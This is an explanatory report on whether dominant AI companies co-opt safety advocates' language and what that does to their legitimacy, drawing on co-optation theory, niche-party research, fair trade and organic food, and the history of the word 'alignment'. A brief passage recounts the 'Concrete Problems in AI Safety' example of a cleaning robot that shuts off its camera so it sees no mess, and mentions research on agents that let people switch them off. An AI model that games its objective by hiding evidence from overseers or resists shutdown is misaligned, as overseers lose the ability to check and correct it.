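# Do dominant AI companies co-opt the language of smaller safety organisations, and what does it do to legitimacy?

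## The organisations, the dispute and what counts as co-optation

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Twenty years ago, two small institutes and a few people scattered across the internet worked on it. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, were arguing for it in speeches to the United Nations.

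Some of the people who first made the case for slowing AI development are unhappy with how the companies have taken it up. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs an advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" without doing anything good with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), had made a similar charge in June. Its article *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accused both companies of wording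 their statements to please worried and enthusiastic audiences at once, "while making no concrete commitments".

The companies answer that they have long been concerned about AI's risks and that their conduct reflects this. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

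There are three competing explanations for why the companies and the advocates now sound alike. The companies may have adopted the advocates' language to relieve pressure on themselves. The advocates may have persuaded them. Or the companies' founders may have held these views all along, in which case neither side took its language from the other. In a company of several thousand people, each explanation can easily be true of some of them.

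In this report, a dominant firm is one of the few companies that lead in building the most capable AI models. Which firms qualify changes over time. Safety advocates are institutes, evaluators and campaign groups that exist mainly to reduce harm from AI and do not sell leading models.

### A shared family tree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of these organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded it with two backers in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within a few years he decided that such a system could be catastrophic unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute changed its purpose to match. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied all kinds of threats to human survival until the university closed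 it in 2024. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to general readers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

DeepMind came out of the same small community. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010. In 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten described Legg as a very early proponent of AI safety who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Legg and Hassabis reached their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Thiel was one of the institute's main donors.

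Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly out of worry that Google alone would hold the technology. Altman was already saying in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, though in the meantime "there'll be great companies". It is hard to tell from the line how far he was joking. According to ControlAI, Amodei attended the 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI's creation. He went on to lead research there. In 2021 he and a group of colleagues left and founded Anthropic. Fortune, which puts the founding in 2020, reported that they left partly because they thought OpenAI put too much weight on commercial products and too little on safety.

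Some of the same funders backed both the safety organisations and the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave to MIRI, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. The foundation Open Philanthropy made grants to MIRI and to Bostrom's institute, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of that came from "rationalists" (the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing) and effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers where they will do the most good.

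The campaign groups came later, with the Center for AI Safety founded in 2022 and ControlAI and PauseAI in 2023. They address governments and the public more than they address other researchers. Several want development stopped, whereas the older institutes mostly wanted the technical problem solved first. Even so, their people often come from the companies. Kokotajlo did, and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has a founder who used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo also counselled the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon before Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public call for a pause.

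Astral Codex Ten compared the relationship between AI safety people and AI companies to a world in which Greenpeace and oil companies belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. The complaint was that safety people not only declined to fight the AI companies but "keep creating them and leading investment in them".

Several founders believed that AI might be catastrophic before they had a company, so it is inaccurate to say that the companies borrowed this belief from outsiders. That description fits certain demands better. In 2022, many people in AI safety thought that nobody knew how to make a superintelligent system safe, and that the best hope was to delay one until somebody did, which is a different plan from carefully building one yourself. The two plans overlap somewhat, since Hassabis had said that the best course near superintelligence might be to pause and study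 the systems in detail. But a company deciding when to pause its own work is very different from governments imposing a pause on everybody.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic is the hardest of these organisations to place because it began as a small, safety-minded challenger to OpenAI and has since become a dominant company itself. It raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021, and was valued at $380 billion by February 2026, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), published in June, gives a valuation of $965 billion. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company "is currently winning that AI race". Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a record public offering of $81.3 billion, at a total value of roughly $1.5 trillion, according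 to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026).

Amodei does not regard this as a departure from the plan. His theory, the "Race to the Top", is that a careful company can raise its rivals' standards through ordinary competition. Others can use the safety techniques it publishes. Good practices attract good staff, and rivals copy those practices to avoid losing people. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the mechanism works better for a company in the lead, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

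The recruitment story is some evidence, but it comes from the person with the most at stake. Dubach objects that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not show that Anthropic caused the similarity, since shared regulatory pressure would produce it too.

The date matters more than the theory when judging co-optation. Anthropic was not a giant taking ideas from small nonprofits in 2021, and it was no longer an outsider by late 2026. In between, it sometimes originated safety proposals and sometimes adopted existing ones, occasionally its own.

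### What co-optation is

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its technical sense in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He defined it as bringing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence. Congress had created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region, but local interests were powerful enough to wreck it. The Authority responded with a doctrine of "grass roots" administration, and ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, which lobbied for better-off farmers.

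The manoeuvre worked, but the Authority's new partners drew it into their quarrels with other New Deal agencies and helped to reverse its policy of keeping land around the reservoirs in public ownership. The absorbed party can change the absorber, a part of the book that people who use "co-opted" to mean "defeated" tend to forget. Selznick also separated formal co-optation, where outsiders get a visible seat and a share of the responsibility but no power, from informal co-optation, where an organisation quietly gives real power to people strong enough to demand it.

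A later study, *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, supports the less comfortable side of his account. It analyses five years of performance data from 500 organisations and concludes that partners in a network can shift an organisation's work towards its more advantaged clients. Everyday usage has meanwhile widened. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Co-opted* covers both the recruitment of outsiders into an elite and the absorption of a smaller or weaker group by another with related interests. The AI dispute is mostly about absorption, though the hiring of safety researchers also involves recruitment.

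William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) offers a way to tell co-optation from success. Gamson followed 53 American challenging groups, active between 1800 and 1945, and scored each on two outcomes, either of which can occur without the other. A group gained acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It gained new advantages if the people it spoke for got what it was asking for.

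| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response | Co-optation |
| No acceptance | Preemption | Collapse |

Co-optation, for Gamson, is a seat at the table and nothing to eat. It was also uncommon: roughly one group in ten ended there, and far more either won outright or collapsed. (His "preemption", where opponents grant the demand but snub the group, has nothing to do with preemption in American AI policy, which means the overriding of state law by federal law.)

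This report combines Selznick and Gamson to define co-optation as taking up a challenger's language, people or proposals in a way that reduces the challenger's pressure without granting what it mainly asked for. Anyone who alleges co-optation has to show both that the pressure was reduced and that the main demands were not granted. The definition doesn't depend on motive, which departs a little from Selznick, so even an entirely sincere executive can co-opt a movement.

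The phrase "what it mainly asked for" is the weak point, because safety advocates ask for different things, and the same act can be a full response to one and co-optation of another. Amodei has proposed "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access to a company, and has named METR as a group that could do the work. This is close to a new advantage, in Gamson's sense, for an organisation that exists to test models, but it offers almost nothing to ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned.

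### What it is not

The more hopeful explanation for the shared language is persuasion, in which a company comes to believe the argument and then behaves differently, even when that is expensive. From outside, the early stages look just like co-optation, because companies change their language before they change their spending.

Companies imitate each other even without a challenger, because customers, insurers or regulators have come to expect a certain document or job title. If five companies publish similar safety policies within two years, pressure from advocates is one of several possible causes.

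Safetywashing means presenting a product, study or policy as a greater contribution to AI safety than it is. A 2022 forum post, *Safetywashing*, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing. It opened with the example of Chevron, which maintains a two-acre butterfly preserve at little cost and spends many millions advertising it. Its AI example was a start-up that aimed to train models to operate all kinds of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". One commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018.

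Safetywashing requires a false impression, whereas a company can co-opt a campaign while describing its own policy accurately, if it uses that policy to weaken the campaign's push for something stronger. Safetywashing is also harder to prove than greenwashing, the charge it is modelled on. A refinery's emissions can be measured, but researchers disagree about which work makes AI safer, so an accusation of safetywashing can amount to a complaint that the company does not favour the accuser's approach.

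Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests over the public's. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, described something close to it when he told the Associated Press that the leading companies were "creating a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Capture harms smaller competitors and the public, but it may not harm safety advocates. A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten described hypothetical rules under which only three big companies could do the most advanced research, and had to do it very slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian", the blogger hated the idea but was prepared to accept it. Capture can therefore happen without co-optation, and the reverse, and an advocate might knowingly accept capture in return for progress on safety.

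### Three kinds of legitimacy

The dispute is about legitimacy as well as policy. Legitimacy is the general belief that an organisation's conduct and claims are proper and deserve to be heard. In a 1995 article on how organisations gain and lose legitimacy, Mark Suchman classified it by what that belief is based on.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. Rolfes argues that, before the big AI companies sell shares, talk of caution helps them look like the safest bet to investors and suppliers. An investor can buy shares for that reason without believing the company is morally good.

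An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing right. Amodei appealed to this in October 2026 when he said that Anthropic had held back Mythos, a powerful model, for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese state control, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) disputes Anthropic's moral legitimacy.

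An arrangement has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and do not think to ask for another. For example, when a government wants to know how fast AI should develop, it asks the chief executives of the companies building it, and many people see that as normal. Karpf challenges this when he asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself.

When companies adopt safety language, they could therefore either raise or lower an advocate's standing. Warnings about extinction sound less eccentric when Sam Altman gives them too, which helps anyone who has been giving them since 2005. But a reporter who can get the warning from Altman has less reason to ring the institute.

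### Five questions for any case

1. Who said it first? Given the family tree, the answer has to be about a specific word, proposal or demand, with a date. "AI risk" is too broad to have an owner.

2. Did the content change when it was adopted? In June 2026 newspapers reported that Anthropic wanted a global pause. ControlAI pointed out that the company had written only that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. Readers can differ over how much such a change matters: a commenter on the forum copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* agreed that Amodei had not called for a pause, but found the company's post and its co-founder's television interview more consistent with each other than ControlAI allowed.

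3. Did the adopter pay a cost? A costly signal is an act that supports a stated belief because someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to pay for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covered an exchange of October 2026 in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's compute deals worth $500 billion and its abandoned promise to stop unilaterally, and Amodei answered with the Mythos delay and other choices that lost the company money. Mowshowitz accepts that those choices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced the company's hand in several of them. A cost counts for less when the company had little choice about paying it.

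4. Who controls the meaning afterwards? Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre and now works for an independent evaluator, told the Associated Press that it is "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means", and that the companies are setting their own auditing parameters and choosing who grades them. Control can also slip the other way. In November 2026 a coalition of nonprofits sued five AI developers and cited the executives' own warnings as evidence that they knew the danger, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

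5. What did the originator gain or lose? Gains include access, money, staff positions and law. The characteristic loss is distinctiveness, meaning whatever supporters, funders and reporters could get from the advocate and not from a larger organisation. Advocates themselves disagree about the balance. Kokotajlo saw political will draining away in September, while his colleague Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), judged Amodei's later essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough".

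## Political parties and fair trade: what happens when large rivals take up an issue

Political scientists can use election results to measure what happens to a small party after a large one takes up its cause. Their findings conflict, seemingly in part because the effect depends on when the large party moved and whether voters believed it. Fair trade and organic food have no comparable regular measure. But they are closer to the AI dispute in one respect, because the large rivals are companies and the movements wanted those companies to change their own conduct.

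### Three ways to treat a small rival

From the 1970s onwards, parties appeared in Western Europe that campaigned mainly on one subject, such as the environment, immigration or a region's independence. Political scientists usually attributed the success or failure of these "niche parties" to the voting system and social conditions. Bonnie Meguid, of the University of Rochester, argued in *Competition Between Unequals* (2005) that the behaviour of the large parties explained it better. In *Position, Salience, and Ownership* (2008), the theoretical chapter of her later book, she calls the fortunes of niche parties "in many respects, the by-products of competition between mainstream parties".

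In older theories of party competition, a party could only shift its position towards a rival's or away from it. Meguid added salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose, and issue ownership, which is the public's belief that one organisation is the most credible on an issue. A large party can dismiss a niche party's issue, accommodate the niche party by adopting its position, or oppose that position.

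| Large party's choice | Prominence of the issue | Distance between the parties | Ownership of the issue | Expected effect on the niche party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Falls | Little change | Little change | Loses votes |
| Accommodate | Rises | Shrinks | May pass to the large party | Loses votes |
| Oppose | Rises | Grows | Niche party's hold strengthens | Gains votes |

Dismissal works without changing anyone's position on the issue, because voters who hear nothing about it from the large parties tend to conclude that it isn't very important. Accommodation is riskier because it draws attention to the issue. Meguid still expected it to work, because a large party has governed before and can pass laws, so voters who want action may choose it over the niche party. A large party can use opposition to build up a niche party that takes votes from its main competitor, even though opposition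 looks self-defeating.

Issue ownership has two parts, which researchers now measure separately. Association is which party people think of when somebody mentions the issue, and competence is which party they expect to handle it best. A small party can keep the association for decades while losing the reputation for competence to a rival that has held office.

Meguid's best-known case of accommodation is the British Green Party, which won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European elections. According to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a University of Rochester account of her book, Labour and the Conservatives both responded by trying to be as green as possible, and Labour eventually took over the issue. At the next European election the Greens got about 3%. The decline lasted a long time but wasn't permanent, since they won four seats in Parliament in 2024.

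A large party can also recruit people from a rival. In 1988 the French Socialists made Brice Lalonde, a leading figure among the French Greens, a junior environment minister without any agreement with the Green party. Sometimes a large party deliberately helps a small one. Before the American presidential election of 2000, the Republican Leadership Council paid for television advertisements praising the environmental record of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, because most of his votes were coming from Democrats. According to the University of Rochester's account, this strategy tipped the election to the Republicans, but no one could establish that, because the contest came down to a few hundred votes in Florida.

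### What Meguid measured

Meguid analysed votes for green and radical-right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. She classified the large parties' strategies mainly using the Comparative Manifesto Project, a database of how much space each party's manifesto gives to each subject, and used other sources to correct a few cases.

Grant and Tilley (2018), in *Fertile soil*, followed her coding for Green parties. They counted a large party as dismissive if environmental questions took up less than 5% of its manifesto, or if favourable and unfavourable statements were roughly balanced, each making up between 40% and 60% of the total. Otherwise, they counted a party with more than 60% favourable statements as accommodating the Greens, and one with less than 40% as opposing them. They then recorded two strategies for each election, one for the main centre-left party and one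 for the main centre-right party.

Grant and Tilley report that, in the 2005 article, opposition from both large parties was associated with a rise of six percentage points in the niche party's vote, while dismissal and accommodation were associated with substantial falls. Six points is a large rise for parties of this size, since Green parties in Grant and Tilley's own data averaged 3.8% of the vote in the elections they contested.

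Meguid's book qualified the result. Dismissal by both large parties was still associated with a lower Green vote, but opposition seemed to help the radical right more than it helped the Greens. No two large parties jointly opposed a Green party during the years she studied, so she could not test that part of the theory for Greens.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 voters would all like a polluted river cleaned up, but only 40 care enough to base their vote on it. Those 40 support a small River Party. The other 60 base their vote on taxes and support a large party with no river policy.

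A voter who cares about the river values each party's offer at the share of the clean-up it promises, multiplied by the chance that it will deliver. The River Party promises all of it, but voters think such a small party has only a 30% chance of getting it done, so its offer is worth 0.30. The large party has said nothing about the river, so its offer is worth 0.

Then the large party promises to clean up 60% of the river. A trusting voter who gives it an 80% chance of delivering values the promise at 0.48 and switches. A distrustful voter who gives it a 20% chance values the promise at 0.12 and stays. The publicity also leads 20 of the tax voters to start voting on the river, and they make the same calculation.

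| Situation | Supporters kept | Newcomers won | River Party's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60% promise, three in four voters trust the large party | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 60% promise, one in four trust it | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 30% promise, three in four trust it | 40 | 20 | 60 |

In these two cases, whether the same promise ruins or helps the River Party depends only on how many people believe the large party. If a share *T* of the river voters trust the large party, the River Party gets (1 − *T*) × 60 votes, so it gains whenever *T* is below one third. More generally, a challenger with *C* supporters whose issue attracts *N* new voters gains when *T* is below *N* / (*C* + *N*).

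In the last case the promise is so small that even trusting voters value it at only 0.24, less than the River Party's offer, so nobody leaves and all the newcomers join. In real life, a token concession would probably attract less publicity than the example assumes. The example also assumes that accommodation makes people care more about the river. If they instead decide that somebody is dealing with it and go back to voting on taxes, *N* is negative and the challenger shrinks even if it keeps its reputation.

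### The contrary evidence

Grant and Tilley tested the theory on 347 national elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015. They found no reliable link between the large parties' strategies and the Green vote. They then modelled the change in the Green vote from one election to the next, which is closer to Meguid's method. In this model, Greens did about 1.2 points better when both large parties accommodated them than when both opposed them. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect is in the opposite direction from the one Meguid found.

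Grant and Tilley attribute the difference to the parties' ages. Most of Meguid's Green parties were new, whereas many of theirs had been contesting elections for decades. When they let the effect of accommodation vary with the number of elections a Green party had contested, they estimated it at −1.38 points plus 0.44 for each election. By that formula, a Green party loses almost a point from accommodation at its first election, is barely affected at its third, and gains three points at its tenth. The statistical evidence is stronger for the upward trend than for the starting loss. Grant and Tilley conclude that if large parties want to smother the Greens this way, "it must be done (practically) at birth".

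Outside circumstances mattered at least as much as strategy. An increase in national wealth from one standard deviation below average to one above added 1.7 points to the Green vote. The same increase in nuclear power's share of electricity added 1.4 points, while in unemployment it took away 2. A small party can therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with anyone copying it.

The best-known challenge to accommodation is *Does accommodation work?* (Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, 2022), which compared 351 shifts in large parties' positions on immigration with changes in the radical-right vote across 108 elections from 1976 to 2017. A one-unit move towards a restrictive position was associated with a change of 0.04 percentage points in the radical right's vote share (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.37). Radical-right parties gained between half a point and two points at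 each election over most of this period, and Krause and colleagues found no sign that imitation slowed them.

A party's total vote can stay level while voters move in both directions, so the authors also looked at individuals. They combined surveys of 144,545 people in 70 elections, which asked how each person had voted in that election and the one before. When a large party moved towards restriction, it lost an extra 0.08% of voters to the radical right and won back an extra 0.04%. The loss was clearly different from zero, but the gain and the net loss of 0.04% were not, so the evidence that accommodation fails is stronger than the evidence that it backfires.

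Adopting radical-right positions backfired under particular conditions. Large parties lost more voters when the radical-right party was well established, defined as having won at least 5% in three consecutive national elections. By the 2010s the net flow of voters was clearly towards the radical right. Large parties that adopted its positions but refused to cooperate with it also did worse than those that adopted its positions without refusing to cooperate.

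In one test, Krause and colleagues did find the kind of effect Meguid predicted. Using a sample and measures much like hers, they found that accommodation reduced the vote of radical-right parties that had not yet reached 5% by a small but statistically significant amount. They attribute this result to the particular combination of data, because neither the voter surveys nor any other version of the test reproduced it. The effect also appears slightly earlier than the theory predicts, since accommodation should work best when a challenger first breaks through.

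### Why the studies disagree

Timing explains some of it. A new party's reputation is unsettled, so a large party can take over an issue before voters firmly connect it with anyone else. Once a party has fought several campaigns on the issue, rivals who take it up mostly remind voters of that party. Jean-Marie Le Pen, who led the French Front National for decades, used to say that voters prefer the original to the copy. In the terms of the worked example, he was claiming that *T* is low.

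Credibility doesn't depend only on age, though. A large party that has argued the opposite for years may sound insincere, and voters may have seen it fail to keep similar promises in office. Krause and colleagues found that when parties that already held a restrictive position hardened it, voters moved both to and from them in greater numbers, and the losses were larger than the gains, even though one might expect such parties to be more convincing.

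Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Large parties tend to imitate a small party when it is rising, so accommodation and the small party's growth would often appear together even if accommodation helped the large parties. Krause and colleagues found that shifts in public opinion did not explain away their result, but party strategists may know things that no survey recorded. The tactic's popularity is also weak evidence that it works. Denis Cohen told the University of Mannheim that moderate parties probably accommodate the radical right because "they simply do not know what else to do".

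All these studies measure votes. A Green party can lose half its support because a government has cleaned up the rivers or because voters believed an empty promise. The first case is close to William Gamson's concept of preemption, in which a group's demands are met but the group isn't recognised. Only the second is co-optation. Researchers can't distinguish the two using vote shares or manifestos, which record what a party promised.

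### Fair trade: more coffee, weaker terms

In fair trade, the small organisations wanted large companies to take part. A Dutch development agency and a Mexican coffee cooperative created the first fair trade label, Max Havelaar, in 1988 to get small farmers' coffee out of charity shops and into supermarkets. A buyer who used the label had to pay at least a minimum price, add a premium for community projects and buy from democratically run cooperatives.

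Starbucks, the first big American buyer, agreed to sell certified coffee in 2000 under pressure from Global Exchange, a campaign group that was preparing protests at its shops. Certified coffee was at first a very small part of its purchases. Procter & Gamble followed in 2003. Nestlé, which activists had been boycotting for decades over its marketing of baby milk, launched a Fairtrade coffee in Britain in 2005.

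TransFair USA, the American certifier, counted about 2 million pounds of certified coffee in 1999 and about 110 million in 2009. Farmers sold much more on fair trade terms than the original specialist shops could have bought.

The founding organisations lost control of what the label meant. A roaster that sold only fair trade coffee and a multinational that sold a little of it could use the same seal, so shoppers could no longer tell them apart by it. Several of the committed roasters left TransFair in protest in 2004. The guaranteed price hardly rose in cash terms for about twenty years, while inflation cut its value by roughly two-fifths. *Who decides what is fair in Fair Trade* (2010) links the argument over that price to two rival models of fair trade, one a branch of corporate social responsibility and the other a "social economy".

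The rule about who could sell also changed. Certifiers already accepted tea and bananas from large estates with hired workers, but they had reserved coffee for small farmers. In 2011 TransFair, by then called Fair Trade USA, announced that it would leave the international federation and begin certifying coffee plantations. It argued, correctly, that plantation workers were poor too. The cooperatives replied that they would now have to compete under the same label with the kind of estate fair trade was meant to protect them from.

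In *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (2010), Jaffee and Howard see such changes as part of a strategy. They argue that large firms entered these markets both to make money and to defuse a threat to their profit margins and their usual ways of buying, pricing and employing. In *Weak Coffee* (2012), Jaffee argues that the co-optation of fair trade coffee happened mainly through the weakening of its standards.

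The certifier's finances help explain how that could happen without anybody intending it. TransFair charged a fee on each pound of coffee, so much of its fee income came from a few large buyers. It lost very little when a committed roaster left, but it had a strong financial reason to listen when a very large buyer found a rule inconvenient.

*Fair Trade Standards, Corporate Participation, and Social Movement Responses* (Jaffee, 2010) classifies how American fair trade groups reacted to the companies' arrival. The roasters left. Others stayed and argued for better terms from inside, and the federation did raise the minimum price in 2008 and again in 2011. Latin American small farmers created their own symbol, which plantations cannot use.

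Once shoppers knew the idea of fair trade, a large company could also do without the label. In 2017 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's took the Fairtrade mark off its own-brand tea in Britain and replaced it with "Fairly Traded", a scheme it designed and ran itself. Tea growers' organisations objected that they would lose control over how to spend the premium. Sainsbury's reasonably said that it could do things Fairtrade did not, such as give farmers long-term advice, but it had also made itself the judge of its own standard.

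Whether this was co-optation depends on the movement's main aim. If the aim was to get more small farmers a guaranteed price, the movement achieved much of this, though on weaker terms than it began with. The case for calling it co-optation is stronger if the aim was to create an alternative to the way large companies trade, because those companies became the movement's biggest customers.

### Organic food: when the standard is law

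Organic farmers in the United States asked for a law instead. Congress passed one in 1990, and sales of organic food grew from about $1 billion that year to almost $27 billion in 2010. During those years, large food companies bought many of the pioneering brands, including Cascadian Farm, which now belongs to General Mills.

A legal standard gave the organic movement something to defend. In 1997 the Department of Agriculture published draft organic rules that could have allowed genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge. It received more than 275,000 comments, most of them furious. The department withdrew the draft, and the final rules banned all three.

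The next dispute was harder to explain to the public. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer in Maine, sued the department for allowing synthetic substances in processed food labelled organic. In 2005 a court agreed with him that the law forbade them. The industry's trade association went to Congress, which changed the law within the year through an amendment to a spending bill. The public had noticed sewage sludge in 1997, but few people follow amendments about processing aids.

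### When the words bind the speaker

Adopted language can also work against the organisation that adopts it. In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how this can happen, using the European Union's decision to admit countries from the former Soviet bloc.

For decades, Western European governments had said that their community was open to every democracy on the continent, and the Treaty of Rome allowed any European state to apply. They risked nothing by saying so while Soviet power kept the eastern countries out. After 1989 those countries asked to join. Several members feared losing farm subsidies, regional funds or influence, and the applicants had almost nothing to bargain with. Schimmelfennig argued that if interests and power alone had decided the matter, the members would have offered trade agreements but not membership.

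The applicants and their supporters inside the European Union repeatedly quoted the members' own declarations to them. Several reluctant governments delayed, but none could refuse outright without seeming to renounce the principles the union claimed to rest on. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004. Schimmelfennig calls the tactic rhetorical action, and the result is rhetorical entrapment, in which others hold an organisation to words it adopted for advantage.

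Entrapment can work even on an insincere speaker, provided the speaker cares what some audience thinks and the words are specific enough for that audience to notice a breach. Someone also has to keep bringing the words up, which the original advocates can do after a large organisation has taken over their language.

Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova disputed this account of the enlargement in 2003. They argued that admitting new members served the existing members' long-term interests in trade and stability, so shame mattered less. Starbucks's motives are similarly unclear. After it began selling some certified coffee, campaigners could ask why it didn't sell more, and in 2009 it roughly doubled its purchases to 40 million pounds. It may have felt trapped by its earlier promises, or it may have decided that the label increased sales.

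### From votes to funds, staff and access

Safety advocates need money, staff, attention and access to people in government rather than votes, and a company's adoption of their language affects each of these differently. Hiring is the most like voting, because a skilled researcher can take only one full-time job, so one who joins a company can't also work full-time for a safety institute. Attention is easier to share. A reporter can quote a chief executive and a campaigner in the same article, and may call the campaigner because the chief executive has made the subject news. Officials have limited hours for meetings, but they can see both. A company with billions in revenue doesn't compete with a nonprofit for grants, but it can make the nonprofit look unnecessary to donors.

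Much of Meguid's reasoning about competence also applies to AI companies. An AI company can delay its own model, while an advocate can only ask it to, so people who want action may reasonably look to the company. But an AI company also builds and sells the systems it warns about, whereas Labour did not own the factories that polluted the rivers. In that respect the company is more like Starbucks or Nestlé than a political party, which gives people an extra reason to doubt it.

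The age effect is hard to apply to AI safety organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has been making its case for far longer than ControlAI, so by analogy with the Greens, imitation should help the institute and hurt the campaign group. But three elections take a decade or more in most countries, and nobody knows the equivalent period in a field where the largest companies can change places within two years. The theory also depends on whether the public already connects the issue with the challenger, and an institute can be old and still be unknown to almost everyone outside its field.

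AI safety also has no single certifier and no written standard for the word "safe". The fair trade dissidents could cite the price that had stayed the same and the change to the plantation rule, and Harvey could cite a statute. AI safety advocates have nothing comparable to cite when they say a company has diluted the idea.

The same vagueness limits entrapment, which the nonprofits attempted in their lawsuit against five AI developers. An executive's warning can help to show what a company knew, but to show what the company promised to do, an advocate needs a commitment with a named threshold or a date.

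## "Alignment" and "safety" become company vocabulary

AI safety lacks a written standard partly because its two main words keep changing meaning. "Alignment" originally meant the problem of controlling machines far more intelligent than people. By 2022 OpenAI was also using it to mean training a language model to do what a customer asked. Some of the same researchers worked on both problems, so it is hard to say that one group simply took the word from another.

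### From Friendly AI to following instructions

Yudkowsky first called the problem "Friendly AI", in about 2001. He meant a system that could improve its own design until it far surpassed people, while keeping goals that were good for humanity. He feared that a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal extremely well, and that nobody could correct it afterwards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called this the control problem.

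In 2014 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began to speak of "value alignment", meaning that a machine's objectives should match those of the people it affects. MIRI, which had been working on the problem for a decade, took the word from him and used it that year in the title of its research plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The plan covered fairly abstract questions, such as how to build an agent that would let people switch it off or change its goals.

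*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the subject respectable among people who trained real systems. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the first author was Dario Amodei, then at Google. The paper describes five kinds of accident, using a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase in its way, or shut off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or behave well in an office but badly in a factory. The fifth problem, scalable oversight, is how to train the robot when a person can check only a little of its work.

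"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to produce imprecise arguments. It mostly used "safety" and hardly mentioned "alignment". Researchers could now run experiments on AI safety and publish them at ordinary conferences, and they could work on it for years without any view on human extinction.

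Paul Christiano, another of the six, supplied the link to chatbots. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like one. The system learned what people wanted from their answers, so nobody had to write it down as a formula. Christiano saw this as a step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In 2018 he proposed that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, a definition that applies to a customer-service bot as well as to a superintelligence.

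OpenAI applied the method to language in InstructGPT (2022). Its earlier model, GPT-3, had learned to continue text, so a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get a list of similar requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to copy. The contractors then ranked the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, and trained the language model to write answers that the second model would score highly. The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

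OpenAI described InstructGPT as better aligned, which was true under Christiano's definition. But it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did when users explicitly asked for it. An AI that does what its user wants is safe only if the user wants something safe, whereas Friendly AI was supposed to be safe for everybody.

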